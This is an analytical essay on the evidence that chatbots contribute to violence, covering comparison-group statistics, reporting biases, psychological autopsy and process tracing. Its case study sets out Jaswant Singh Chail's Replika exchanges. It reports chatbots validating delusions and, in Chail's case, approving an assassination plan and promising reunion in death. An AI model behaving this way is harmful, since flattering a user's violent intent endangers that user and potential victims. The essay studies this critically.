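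Clemmow and colleagues started with an existing dataset of 125 lone-actor terrorists who had planned attacks in the United States, Europe or Australia between 1990 and 2015. Three coders had searched news reports, court documents and similar public sources for more than 200 characteristics of each person, and senior researchers had settled the coders' disagreements. Clemmow and colleagues turned most of these characteristics into survey questions and put them to 2,108 people aged 18 to 50 in the United Kingdom, the United States and Western Europe. They recruited the respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in academic research.

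| More common among the lone-actor terrorists | More common among the survey respondents |
|---|---|
| Criminal convictions, prison, substance abuse | Chronic stress, bullying in childhood |
| Diagnosed mental disorder, low self-control, thrill-seeking | Money problems, difficult personal relationships |
| Military experience, unemployment, recent job loss | A death in the family, physical or verbal assault |
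| A recent crisis, escalating anger, experience of prejudice or injustice | Being disrespected, ignored or let down by a broken promise |
| Dropping out of school or university | University experience, having children |

Bullying, chronic stress and money problems were all more common among ordinary respondents than among the terrorists, though a reader of attackers' biographies might well take them for warning signs. On average, respondents reported 5.3 recent difficulties from the less sensitive part of the list, against 3.2 for the terrorists. The terrorists scored higher on the more sensitive items, such as a stated desire to hurt others or access to a stockpile of weapons.

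Contact with extremism was also fairly common among the public. Of the 706 respondents asked directly about sensitive matters, 19.6% had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda, 10.9% had interacted with extremists online and 7.2% had met members of an extremist group in person. Most such contact was more common among the terrorists, but Clemmow and colleagues found no reliable difference for reading propaganda by earlier lone attackers (11.9% of respondents) or reading material about them (18.7%). Police who find a previous attacker's manifesto on a suspect's computer have good reason to take it seriously, but these figures suggest that more than one in ten members of the public might have read something similar.

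Clemmow and colleagues warn that a factor can be more common in the general population and still be highly relevant to a particular case. Their findings therefore don't mean that stress is harmless, or that it protects people from becoming terrorists. Money problems might finally lead one man with a violent temper and an ideology to attack, while millions of others with the same debts do not. The study shows only that we can't tell from attackers alone which of their experiences distinguish them from other people.

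### Where the comparison is weak

The study compares what journalists and courts wrote about attackers with what members of the public reported about themselves. Coders often could not tell whether an experience had not happened to an attacker or had just not been reported. Clemmow and colleagues give the example of a friend breaking a promise. A survey respondent may remember this, but a reporter covering a bombing is unlikely to learn it about the bomber, or to print it. They accept that this difference in method may explain some of the extra stress that the public appeared to have.

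The comparison of contact with extremism is probably biased in the other direction. Investigators and reporters look hard for extremist material in an attacker's past, whereas a respondent may not want to admit reading any. Both would exaggerate the gap between terrorists and the public.

The groups also differed in other ways. Men made up 97.6% of the terrorists but only 45.1% of the respondents, so characteristics that are more common in men, such as criminal convictions and military service, would be more common among the terrorists even if they had nothing to do with terrorism. The terrorists' average age was 33.6, compared with 30.1 for the respondents, and the survey excluded anyone over 50. Some of the terrorists planned their attacks in the early 1990s, when very few people could have read propaganda online. The respondents were not a representative sample of any country, although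 26.2% of them had a mental disorder, which is close to the 25.0% reported for the general population in other research.

Clemmow and colleagues tried to get around respondents' reluctance with the unmatched count technique. They gave 703 people lists of five harmless statements and asked only how many were true of them. Another 699 people received the same lists with one sensitive statement added to each. Because the lists were assigned at random, the rise in the average count should equal the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true. For online contact with extremists, the average was 1.15 with five statements and 0.75 with six. This gives an estimate that minus 40.3% of people had been in contact with extremists online, which is impossible.

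The indirect method gave negative estimates for 17 of the 25 items. It also did badly on a question that few people would have reason to answer dishonestly. It estimated that 27.4% had read material from any political group, but 56.1% said they had when asked directly. Perhaps an alarming statement made people wary of the whole list, or they counted carelessly. The researchers used the direct answers instead. These are more plausible, but because the indirect method failed, nobody knows how many respondents concealed something, and 19.6% could be too low.

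A survey of chatbot use would face similar difficulties. Police can read an attacker's conversations, but researchers would usually have to ask people in the comparison group about theirs, and some may not admit to having a chatbot girlfriend.

### The odds ratio

The usual measure for this kind of comparison is the odds ratio. The odds of exposure in a group are the number of people who were exposed divided by the number who were not. The odds ratio is the odds among attackers divided by the odds among comparable people who attacked nobody. A ratio of 1 means no association. Because attacks are rare, a ratio of 3 means that exposed people were about three times as likely to attack, though not necessarily because of the exposure.

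Suppose 60% of comparable young adults use chatbots. Their odds of use are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 12 of 20 attackers used chatbots, the attackers' odds are 12 to 8, which is also 1.5. The odds ratio is therefore 1.0, which means there is no association between chatbot use and being an attacker. A newspaper could still truthfully report that most of the attackers had used a chatbot.

If 16 of the 20 attackers used chatbots, their odds are 16 to 4, or 4.0, and the odds ratio is 4.0 divided by 1.5, or about 2.7. With only 20 people, this estimate is very imprecise. The 95% interval, roughly the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.9 to 8, even if one treats the 60% as known exactly. An exact method for small samples raises the upper end to about 11. So the data would fit a large association, a small one or none.

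A result that showed no added risk would be just as uncertain. If 12 of the 20 attackers used chatbots, the interval for the ratio would run from about 0.4 to 2.4, so chatbot users could still be twice as likely to attack as other people. If 70% of attackers used chatbots, compared with the same 60% of the public, the list would need nearly 100 attackers to rule out equal risk.

The calculation is impossible for the seven well-known cases because all seven people used chatbots. It should start with a set of attackers selected without regard to whether they used chatbots.

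### Which use, and by whom?

The 60% in the example is close to real figures for young Americans. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) and found that 66% of those aged 18 to 29 ever use chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those aged 65 and over. The figure for all adults was 49%.

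Using the wrong one of these figures can create a false association. If 12 of 20 young attackers used chatbots and a researcher compared them with all adults, the odds ratio would be about 1.6 only because the attackers were young. Pew's survey also covered only American adults, so it doesn't show how common chatbot use is among teenagers in Finland or British Columbia.

The comparison also depends on the date. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who use ChatGPT rose from 33% in 2023 to 43% in 2024, 58% in 2025 and 61% in 2026, although the question changed slightly in 2026. If 16 of 20 young attackers used ChatGPT, the odds ratio would be 2.6 using the 2026 figure and 8.1 using the 2023 figure. A study that pools several years of attacks therefore has to compare each attacker with people of the same age in the same period.

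Even a perfectly matched comparison would show little if it measured only whether people had ever used a chatbot, because that combines very different uses. In Pew's survey, 54% of adults under 30 used chatbots to search for information, 20% for emotional support or advice and 7% for companionship. Varga's idea of the chatbot as an environment concerns long, emotional conversations, which are closer to companionship than to searching for information.

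Mixing these uses together can hide a real effect. If using a chatbot for companionship tripled a young adult's risk of committing an attack and every other use had no effect, the odds ratio for any use would be only about 1.2 with Pew's figures, because the 7% who use chatbots for companionship are far outnumbered by the 59% who use them only for other things. Researchers would need about 500 attackers to distinguish a ratio that small from 1. Clemmow and colleagues' dataset contained 125 attackers, from 26 years and three continents.

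The hypothetical threefold risk would be much easier to detect if the study measured only companionship use, since companionship users would make up about 18% of attackers and 7% of everybody else. A good study would also record the number of hours, the kind of conversation and whether those conversations began before the person first considered violence. Asking a chatbot about targets is part of preparing an attack, so counting it as exposure would raise the odds ratio even if the chatbot had no influence on the decision to attack.

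### How cases come to light

Nobody has yet published such a comparison using attackers selected without regard to chatbot use. The cases the public sees depend on who searches for them and what they search for.

Some cases come from journalists. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* refers to reporting by Futurism and Rolling Stone on delusional fixations that ChatGPT reinforced and that led to harassment, domestic violence and stalking. Reporters on this subject look for people whose chatbots made things worse. Someone whose chatbot calmed them down has no reason to call a reporter, and a man who stalked his former wife without using a chatbot would get local coverage at most.

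Other cases become known through lawsuits. The suit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a "personalized plan" to help her murder him. A lawyer suing a chatbot company needs evidence that the chatbot did something wrong, so cases in which it behaved well will seldom become lawsuits. The number of suits also depends on how the courts handle them. According to OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*, a court grouped a number of mental health cases against the company into a single proceeding in California, and the plaintiffs' lawyers said they intended to file more. Any later rise in filings would partly reflect those plans.

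Police are increasingly asking for chatbot records. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the second half of 2025. Requests for other account data rose from 224 to 620. These requests concern all kinds of investigation, and OpenAI does not break them down by crime. But if detectives now check ChatGPT as they check a phone, they will find more attackers who used it than they did two years ago, even if attackers' habits have not changed. They will not learn whether an attacker's law-abiding classmates used it too, because no one obtains a warrant for the classmates' conversations.

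The companies see users nobody else sees, including some who talk about killing but never kill. In March 2026 a 25-year-old Florida man began telling ChatGPT about a break-up, and his messages soon became threats of rape and murder. OpenAI reported him to the FBI and police arrested him in May, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of a USA Today story, *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

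This man would appear in collections of chatbot cases if he had killed his former girlfriend, but a list of attackers leaves him out because he did not. He is also hard to place in a comparison group of people who did not attack, since the arrest may be what stopped him. The chatbot's contribution is unclear from the police file, which contained two months of his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies, and the woman said he had long been jealous and controlling.

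There may be many more such people. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The total could reflect more dangerous users, a lower threshold for referral since Tumbler Ridge, or simply more users. The company's filters also affect who is referred. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* that automated systems can pick up signs of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance". It plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

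### The 185 reports to a support group

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), a study led from King's College London, is the largest analysis so far of people who believe that a chatbot harmed them. It covers 185 accounts, 95 from affected people and 90 from their relatives, partners or friends. The Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, collected them through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account and recorded what it described.

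Of the 185 accounts, 102 described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Only three accounts described a chatbot challenging someone's beliefs. These counts don't measure how chatbots usually behave, because everyone who filled in the form had already concluded that AI had harmed someone. A person whom a chatbot had talked out of a delusion would be unlikely to visit the site.

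Five accounts described harm to other people, but this count is uncertain. The two raters disagreed about whether about 12 accounts belonged in this category, more than twice the number that ended up in it after a third rater settled the disputes. They agreed on 93.5% of accounts, but because both almost always answered "no," they would have agreed on about 91% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.27 on this item.

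Kappa tends to be low for rare events, but rarity does not fully explain the low agreement on "harm to others". The raters reached 0.65 on whether an account mentioned an arrest, which happened in nine cases, and agreed perfectly on deaths by suicide. "Harm to others" may be a vaguer category to look for in a short, unverified account. The form for relatives and friends also had no box for violence against another person except "other", though it had boxes for arrest, psychosis, divorce and many other harms. Morrin and colleagues caution that an outcome missing from an account may still have occurred.

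The analysis also shows that first-hand and second-hand accounts differ greatly. Isolation appeared in 84% of second-hand accounts but 31% of first-hand ones, and loss of insight in 60% against 22%. People with delusions may not notice these things, or families may write only about the worst cases. By contrast, 55% of first-hand accounts mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but only 9% of second-hand ones did, because the second-hand form had no question about it. Anyone who read only the families' accounts would think that most of these people had been mentally well before they used the chatbot. After an attack in which the attacker dies, the family's account is often the only one available.

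Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection" and say that these provide no estimate of prevalence and no evidence of causality. Unlike Pew's survey, they recorded intensive use, meaning use during most waking hours or repeated sessions of eight hours or more, and found it in 42 accounts. This is much closer to the exposure people worry about than "ever uses a chatbot", but nobody can say whether 42 is a lot unless they know how many contented users spend as long with one.

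### Counting distress among all users

Unlike support groups and newspapers, companies can supply the number of users. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15%, partly the same people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI did not include a similar estimate for violence towards others.

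In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) calculate that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is roughly 560,000 people. They note that nobody outside OpenAI has validated the figures, and that the figures don't show how many of these people had ordinary psychosis and how many had AI-associated delusions.

Such figures help keep the famous cases in proportion. Even if journalists and lawyers had found only one in a hundred of the violent incidents that involve delusional chatbot users, almost all users with possible signs of psychosis or mania would have attacked nobody. Any explanation of the Soelberg killing that relies only on a deluded man and an agreeable chatbot is therefore incomplete, since that combination must occur very often without a killing.

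The figures can't show whether chatbots cause psychosis. A person who is already psychotic will write psychotic messages, so the figure could be 0.07% whether ChatGPT made all these people ill or none of them. To tell the difference, one would have to know how often psychosis arises in similar people who don't use chatbots. The weekly figures also don't give an annual total. If the same people show signs every week, the year's total is about 560,000, but if different people do each week, it is 29 million.

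Detection errors add to the uncertainty. OpenAI explains that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 700 users in a million are psychotic, and a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. It will correctly flag 693 people and wrongly flag 9,993, so only about one flag in 15 will be right. OpenAI's own filter must wrongly flag fewer than 1% of healthy users, or OpenAI would have reported far more than 0.07%. But a filter that wrongly flagged seven users in every 10,000 could produce the whole 0.07%. OpenAI also warns that small changes in measurement can have a large effect on such numbers and that later figures may not be comparable.

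### What cases without a comparison group are good for

A single case can answer some questions without a comparison group. The Florida State University log shows that ChatGPT's safeguards don't always stop it from helping an attacker. A single case can also show that a chatbot can influence someone towards violence, as the Gavalas case might, if the evidence about that person is good enough to rule out other explanations.

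A list of cases can be strong evidence of general causation when the outcome almost never happens otherwise. But people attacked their schools, their mothers and passing strangers before 2022, and most of the people in these seven cases had the kinds of troubles that researchers had been finding in attackers for years.

Cases can also suggest hypotheses to test. Au Yeung and colleagues describe a course that many reported cases of AI-associated delusions seem to follow, from harmless everyday use through a gradual drift in which the chatbot affirms stranger and stranger beliefs. They call their summary of these patterns "hypothesis-generating". One hypothesis it suggests is that long emotional conversations cause the harm. If so, people who talk to a chatbot for hours about their lives should fare worse than similar people who spend as many hours using it to write code.

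Morrin and colleagues report that 58 of the 102 people with delusions in their sample had grandiose beliefs and 35 had persecutory ones, and they suggest that flattery from chatbots might explain the difference. If so, grandiose beliefs should be more common among these people than among psychiatric patients whose delusions began without a chatbot. That would matter for violence because Soelberg's alleged delusion about his mother was persecutory.

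## How far can one person's path to violence be reconstructed afterwards?

To rule out other explanations for an attack, an investigator has to work out what the attacker believed, wanted and did over months or years, often after the attacker has died. Researchers who study lone actors do this using court papers and newspapers, and psychiatrists study suicides in a similar way by interviewing relatives. Both groups have described where their methods fail, and most of those failures would also affect an attempt to trace a chatbot's role in an attack.

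### Life histories from court papers and news

Terrorism researchers use public documents mainly because they have few other sources. Consistent police data are generally lacking, and terrorists are hard to interview and often unreliable (LaFree and Gill, *Strengths and Weaknesses of Open Source Data for Studying Terrorism*, 2024). Lone actors, however, attract a lot of coverage. In a project that began in 2011, Gill could establish the education of 65% of the lone actors studied, compared with less than 10% in an earlier sample of Provisional IRA members (*The Data Collection Challenge*, 2020).

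Gill's team began with a codebook, a list of questions to answer about every attacker. They drew the questions from earlier work on terrorism and on assassins and tried them out on a few cases. The list had more than 180 questions and later grew to more than 220. Three coders worked through each attacker's record separately, as in the dataset that Clemmow and colleagues used. When a coder found an answer, they saved the whole article, highlighted the passage and noted which question it answered, so that anyone could check it later. The team reconciled the first two coders' answers, then reconciled the result with the third coder's.

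When coders disagreed, Gill's team used the more reliable source. They ranked trial transcripts and final court decisions highest, followed by sworn affidavits, indictments, assessments of a defendant's mental competence and local newspaper reports of trials. They trusted the attacker's own statements less, because attackers may lie, and were similarly wary of arrest warrants and expert witnesses. Other media ranked last, from serious newspapers down to personal blogs.

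This ranking is by type of document, but the same document can be strong evidence on one point and weak on another. A court judgment is excellent evidence of when a man bought a weapon, but the judge may have had little except the man's own word about why he bought it. This difference also explains an apparent conflict with a newer dataset on mass public shootings, whose compilers filed more than 280 requests for official records. *Introducing Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings (SISMS)* puts a perpetrator's own writings in the top tier if they came through official channels. A diary or chat log from a police file is almost certainly genuine, but what the attacker wrote in it may still be untrue.

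### Silence, thin reporting and hindsight

Newspapers seldom report what an attacker did not do, so Gill's coders found a definite "no" less than 5% of the time, usually where a newspaper had corrected an earlier mistake. They therefore recorded a "no" wherever the sources did not support a "yes". If coders applied this rule to chatbot use, they would record a "no" for every attacker whose phone nobody had searched, including any who had used a chatbot.

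Suppose that, out of 125 attackers, the sources report chatbot use by 20, rule it out for 5 and contain nothing on the other 100. Counting the unknown cases as non-users gives 16%. If all 100 were users, the true figure would be 96%. In *Studying Terrorism Empirically*, Safer-Lichtenstein, LaFree and Loughran (2017) calculated similar bounds, which assume nothing about the missing cases, for a database of political extremists who radicalized in the United States. They found that basic estimates could vary dramatically with the amount of missing data and how researchers handled it.

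Different teams can also get different answers to the same question. Gill compared the project's figures with those of Countering Lone-Actor Terrorism (CLAT), which used a different definition but similar questions. CLAT reported social isolation in 28% of cases and Gill's team in 52.9%. The figures were 46% and 63.9% for telling someone about the attack beforehand, and 17.5% and 50.4% for owning a bomb-making manual. Gill thinks CLAT undercounted but says the reasons for the gaps are not entirely clear. CLAT's figures are lower on all six items Gill lists, which could be because its coders found fewer sources or because Gill's coders accepted weaker evidence for a "yes".

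Accounts of an attacker's path to violence sometimes include weak evidence. In 2014 Numan Haider stabbed two counterterrorism officers in Melbourne, and it emerged that his family had urged him to see a counsellor about erratic behaviour. Gill thinks they were probably worried about radicalization, not mental illness, but people often treat cases like this as proof of a link between the two. Gill also warns that after research connected lone actors with mental health problems, reporters began to describe attackers as mentally disordered on very little evidence. Reporters who expect AI to matter could similarly describe an attacker's few ordinary questions to a chatbot as a relationship with it.

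Police files give a somewhat fuller picture than public sources. When Gill's group worked with Greater Manchester Police, the results broadly matched those from public sources. The files had more detail on what attackers told other people, what bystanders noticed and what extremist material the attackers used, but missing information was still common.

Even a very full case file will not settle how people later describe an attacker's motive. Ebbrecht and Lindekilde (2023), in *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence*, studied a gunman who killed two students at Aarhus University in Denmark in 1994. They were the first researchers given full access to the police files, more than 2,000 pages that include a suicide letter, diary entries and interviews with family. They found signs of a hatred of women like that of today's incels, men who define themselves by their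 lack of sexual partners. Detectives had noticed a possible misogynist motive at the time, but journalists and the public came to remember the attack simply as a school shooting, partly because that was a familiar category in 1994 and "incel" was not.

Ebbrecht and Lindekilde argue for leaving room for several motives at once, because relabeling the attack an incel attack would only replace an old category with a current one. People who reconstruct attacks in 2026 face a similar temptation to use "AI radicalization" because it is now a familiar label. Some of the cases that fit it best will look different in twenty years.

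### Asking the people who knew the attacker

Many attackers die, including Van Rootselaar and Soelberg, so investigators have to ask people who knew them. Suicide researchers have a formal method for this, called psychological autopsy. *A psychological autopsy study of suicide among Inuit in Nunavut* says that Shneidman developed the method to help determine the cause of suspicious deaths, particularly to tell suicides from killings. Interviewers ask relatives and friends open questions and also use standard questionnaires that can produce a psychiatric diagnosis.

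In *The Role of Adolescence in Development Paths Toward Suicide*, for instance, investigators interviewed each informant two or three times, usually for two to three hours, between 6 and 18 months after the death. They checked the answers against hospital files and, where they could, diaries. The paper cites a validation study by Schneider and colleagues, in which diagnoses made this way had a kappa above 0.84 for most of the main psychiatric disorders. A kappa that high means that different interviewers, or the same interviewer on another day, usually reach the same diagnosis. It doesn't show that the informant remembered correctly, because two interviewers who hear the same mistaken story can reach the same wrong diagnosis.

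*Impulsivity and aggression in suicide across age and sex* reports that many earlier studies also supported the method's accuracy, but it warns that relatives of people who died by suicide may give more weight to impulsive or aggressive behaviour when they look back. After someone has killed, relatives have an even stronger reason to search their memories for such behaviour. They may recall an evening when the person shouted about the council more readily than the many evenings the person spent watching television.

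Relatives can also err in the opposite direction, by underreporting problems. *Differences between children and adolescents who commit suicide and their peers*, a Norwegian psychological autopsy study based on interviews with parents, notes that people tend to remember the dead positively. Both the suicide victims and a comparison group of accident victims had "better" results on some measures than living young people, which suggests that bereaved parents underreport problems. The paper also notes that a label such as depression, applied after the death, may help a family explain it. Pointing to a chatbot could similarly help an attacker's family explain the attack without blaming his character or anyone who lived with him. The family's explanation may still be right, but this possibility is a reason to look for evidence from before the attack.

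*The epistemology of death* points out that grief, guilt and social expectations all affect what informants say. After an attack, informants also face other pressures, such as a pending lawsuit or a friend's fear of being asked why he did not call the police. A surviving attacker may want to seem important or ill. Interviewing more people does not necessarily solve this. *How to integrate proxy data from two informants in life event assessment* reports that earlier suicide studies used between one and ten informants, that informants commonly contradicted one another, and that there is no agreed rule on how many to ask.

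The people closest to an attacker do not know everything about him. Gill's team first tested its codebook on the case of Daniel Tovey, a British right-wing extremist who apparently hoped to start a race war. Police found weapons and bomb-making materials in his home before he attacked anyone. Tovey had been married to a Chinese woman and had had relationships with several black women, one of which lasted more than 16 years. None of these women knew about his racist views, so a psychological autopsy that relied on them would have missed his motive.

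*Is there still a place for psychological autopsy in suicide research?* (2024) reviews 22 papers on the method's weaknesses. It adds two newer gaps to the familiar problems of bias and poor standardization: the use of modern communication channels and "invisible informants". The second term would suit people whom the dead person knew only online. A chatbot company's records could fill part of that gap.

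### What a chat log adds, and what is missing from it

A chat log avoids several of these faults. Each message is dated, so an investigator can see whether a grievance came before or after a particular reply. The log contains the original words rather than someone's memory of them, and they were written before anyone knew how things would end. Most importantly, it includes both sides of the conversation. If a friend had encouraged an attacker in a pub, investigators would depend on the friend to admit it, whereas a complete log shows what the chatbot wrote.

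A chat log covers only what the user typed into one service. It doesn't include arguments at home, videos he watched or conversations he had on other apps. A gap of three weeks might mean that he had lost interest, opened a second account or gone on holiday. Users can delete conversations, and the parties to a case choose which passages to publish. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge litigation understandably withheld the conversations about weapons and explosives, but those would best show how far ChatGPT helped. Dead people and their correspondents also have an interest in privacy, which is a reason not to release everything.

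It is even harder to establish whether the person meant what he wrote. People write to chatbots to joke, to test them, to draft fiction and to act out fantasies, and companion apps encourage this. A man who tells a chatbot that he is an assassin may be confessing, playing or doing some of both. A reply that seems sinister after an attack may also have meant little to him when he received it. Investigators can't settle either question from the log alone and have to compare it with what he did outside the conversation, such as buying a weapon or saying goodbye to someone.

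### Testing one explanation against another

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to choose between explanations of a single event. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four kinds of test, which differ in how much passing supports a hypothesis and how much failing weakens it.

- In a hoop test, the hypothesis has to pass to survive, but passing does not prove it. If a chatbot gave Martin, the invented man from earlier, the idea of attacking the official, he must have started using it before he had the idea. If he had already written the plan in a notebook, the hypothesis is dead.
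- In a smoking-gun test, passing strongly confirms the hypothesis, but failing only weakens it somewhat. A message from Martin to his sister saying that he had never considered violence until the chatbot suggested it would be a smoking gun. Most people never write such a message, so its absence would mean little.
- A doubly decisive test does both jobs, confirming one explanation and eliminating the others. Such evidence is rare.
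- A straw-in-the-wind test does neither. It makes an explanation slightly more or less likely.

Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, and in a 2019 addendum recommends newer work that treats the strength of evidence as a matter of degree. The basic tool is the likelihood ratio, the probability of finding a piece of evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of finding it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

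Suppose that, before reading Martin's log, an investigator thinks there is a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that the chatbot strengthened his intention. In the log, Martin calls the chatbot the only one who understood him. Perhaps 80% of men in his position would write this if the chatbot were strengthening their intention, and 60% would write it anyway. The ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.6, or about 1.3, which raises the probability only from 25% to 31%. Suppose instead that Martin threw the knife away, told the chatbot that he had given up, received a reply urging him to reconsider, and bought another knife within the hour. If the investigator would expect this in 10% of cases where the chatbot had strengthened the man's intention and 1% of cases where it had not, the ratio is 10 and the probability rises from 25% to 77%.

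All these percentages are guesses. Estimating them is still useful because the investigator has to consider how likely the evidence would be if the chatbot had made no difference, which is easy to forget when a log is shocking. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a page of agreeable replies is about equally likely whether or not the chatbot influenced the user. Fifty such replies all come from the same tendency, so treating them as independent evidence and multiplying their likelihood ratios together would produce false certainty.

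More than one rival explanation can also be true. Collier's addendum credits this point to Zaks, and it applies to illness and chatbot use as it did to smoking and drinking.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

The case of Jaswant Singh Chail, which ended without injury, is one of the best documented in which a chatbot encouraged someone planning an attack. On Christmas Day 2021, Chail, then 19, entered a private part of the Windsor Castle grounds with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) sets out the evidence at length because the sentence depended on Chail's mental state, about which three psychiatrists disagreed.

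The table puts Chail's actions beside the chatbot's replies. Most of the replies come from Hilliard, one comes from a BBC report (Singleton, Gerken and McMahon, 2023, *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*), and one comes from an Associated Press report (Melley, 2023, *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II*).

| Date in 2021 | What Chail did | What the chatbot replied |
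|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Conceived the plan, by his own later account; applied to the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police | Not yet in use |
| September | Searched online for "Sandringham Christmas" | Not yet in use |
| 9 November | Bought the crossbow | Not yet in use |
| 2 December | Joined Replika and created a companion called Sarai | |
| 5 December | Said he was an assassin and asked if it still loved him | "Absolutely I do", in the version Singleton and colleagues quote without a date |
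| 11 December | Said he would probably die achieving his purpose | It wanted to prevent that, and his purpose was to live |
| 13 December | Asked if he was mad, delusional or insecure | It did not think so |
| 17 December | Said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen | "That's very wise", in an exchange that Melley places about a week before the arrest |
| 18 December | Asked whether its love was only programming | It was an AI; a day later, their love was real |
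| 21 December | Recorded a video announcing the assassination | |
| 22 December | Asked if he could act earlier than planned; booked a train to Windsor | That would be all right |
| 24 December | Said he would die the next day | It would never let that happen, but they would be united in death |
| 25 December | Entered the castle grounds and surrendered | |

Even this record is a small selection of the messages. Singleton and colleagues report that Chail and the chatbot exchanged more than 5,000, and Hilliard refers to about 30 of them.

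Chail's own accounts are less dependable than these dates. He kept a journal as a draft email, mostly without reliable dates, and wrote in it, "I will remove the parts of me lying." The prosecution and defence accepted that he might have rewritten entries to fit a particular story. In the journal he dated the plan to his early schooldays. He told one psychiatrist that he had planned for two or three months, and another that he conceived the plan in early 2021 to give his life a purpose, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. In April 2022 he said that after his arrest he had made everything sound "bigger than it was".

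Hilliard concluded that Chail's plan dated from early 2021. Chail gave that date in March 2023, after his health had improved, and Hilliard was sure that he had no wish to backdate the plan. The date also increased Chail's responsibility, because it placed the plan before he became psychotic, which Hilliard thought happened in September at the earliest.

The psychiatrists disagreed about the illness more than about the chatbot. Brown and Hafferty, who had both treated Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he was psychotic during the offences. Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought he was a lonely, depressed young man who knew he was talking to a machine. Hilliard accepted that Chail was psychotic by 25 December. Yet Brown thought Chail was particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot seemed to have given him, and Blackwood thought it may have served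 to "bolster and reinforce the defendant's intentions". The agreement between Brown and Blackwood carries some weight because they differed on much else, but both were interpreting the same man and much of the same material.

It is also unclear what Chail meant by "Sarai". He said that he had heard a female voice since childhood, after sexual abuse, and he came to believe that this voice and the chatbot were the same person. When he told doctors that Sarai had encouraged him, he could have meant the app, the voice or both. If a particular remark appears in the chat log, we can tell that it came from the app. The log can also be used to correct the experts' chronology. In Hilliard's summary, Hafferty placed Chail's relationship with the chatbot in "the last months before the offence", but Chail had joined Replika only 23 days before it.

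### The idea, the means and the timing

The chatbot did not give Chail the idea, because he was planning an attack before he started using Replika. The hypothesis that it did therefore fails a hoop test, a condition it must meet to be true. It fails even if one disregards everything he said about early 2021. In September he searched for the royal family's Christmas, and on 9 November he bought the crossbow, more than three weeks before he joined the app. Neither fact depends on his memory or his journal.

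The published exchanges also contain no sign that the chatbot helped Chail obtain his weapon or equipment. He had looked for a gun on the dark web before he ordered the crossbow. In early December he bought an escape ladder and a spray that masks human scent. On 11 December he told the chatbot that he was trying something to hide his scent, but he didn't ask for advice. A message recommending the ladder or the spray before he ordered them would be very strong evidence that the chatbot helped. One could exist among the thousands of unpublished messages, but nobody has reported it.

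Whether the chatbot influenced Chail's choice of place is a little less certain. In September he was searching for Sandringham, the Queen's country house, and in December he went to Windsor. He wrote in his journal that a confident voice had told him the target would be where he planned, although Sarai had said it would be at a castle. The chatbot's remark might have influenced his choice, but so might news about where the Queen was spending Christmas. To find out, an investigator would need the date of the remark and his searches from the same days.

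The log includes one direct request for advice on timing. On 22 December Chail asked the chatbot whether he could go after his target earlier than planned. It reassured him, and he booked his train ticket the same day. He told it, "We might possibly meet earlier than expected." If he had meant to act in January, the reply may have brought the attempt forward and so been one of its causes. But his September search suggests that he already had Christmas in mind, and he recorded his farewell video the day before he asked. Hilliard does not say what the original date was, so the exchange is only weak evidence that the chatbot brought the attempt forward.

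### Persistence and surrender

The strongest argument that the chatbot had an effect is that it helped Chail keep going when he might have given up. During the last three weeks he repeatedly asked it for approval and mostly got it. It told him that it loved him, that he was not mad and that they would be together after death. He later told Brown that being united with the chatbot, Sarai, in the afterlife was quite a big motivation. The promise of reunion matters more than the flattery because he expected to be killed, and the promise could have removed a reason to stop.

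However, he had kept the plan going since at least September without the chatbot. He was depressed and wanted to die, and he said that the other figures he saw and heard had encouraged him too. His questions also led the chatbot toward the answers it gave. The chatbot probably made it somewhat easier for him to continue, but the evidence does not show that he would have stopped without it.

The chatbot may also have mattered as a listener. Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai. But there is little sign that without it he would have told a friend who could have called the police. He also wrote that he had told a horse in a field who he was and what he was planning, so he may have wanted listeners who could not interfere.

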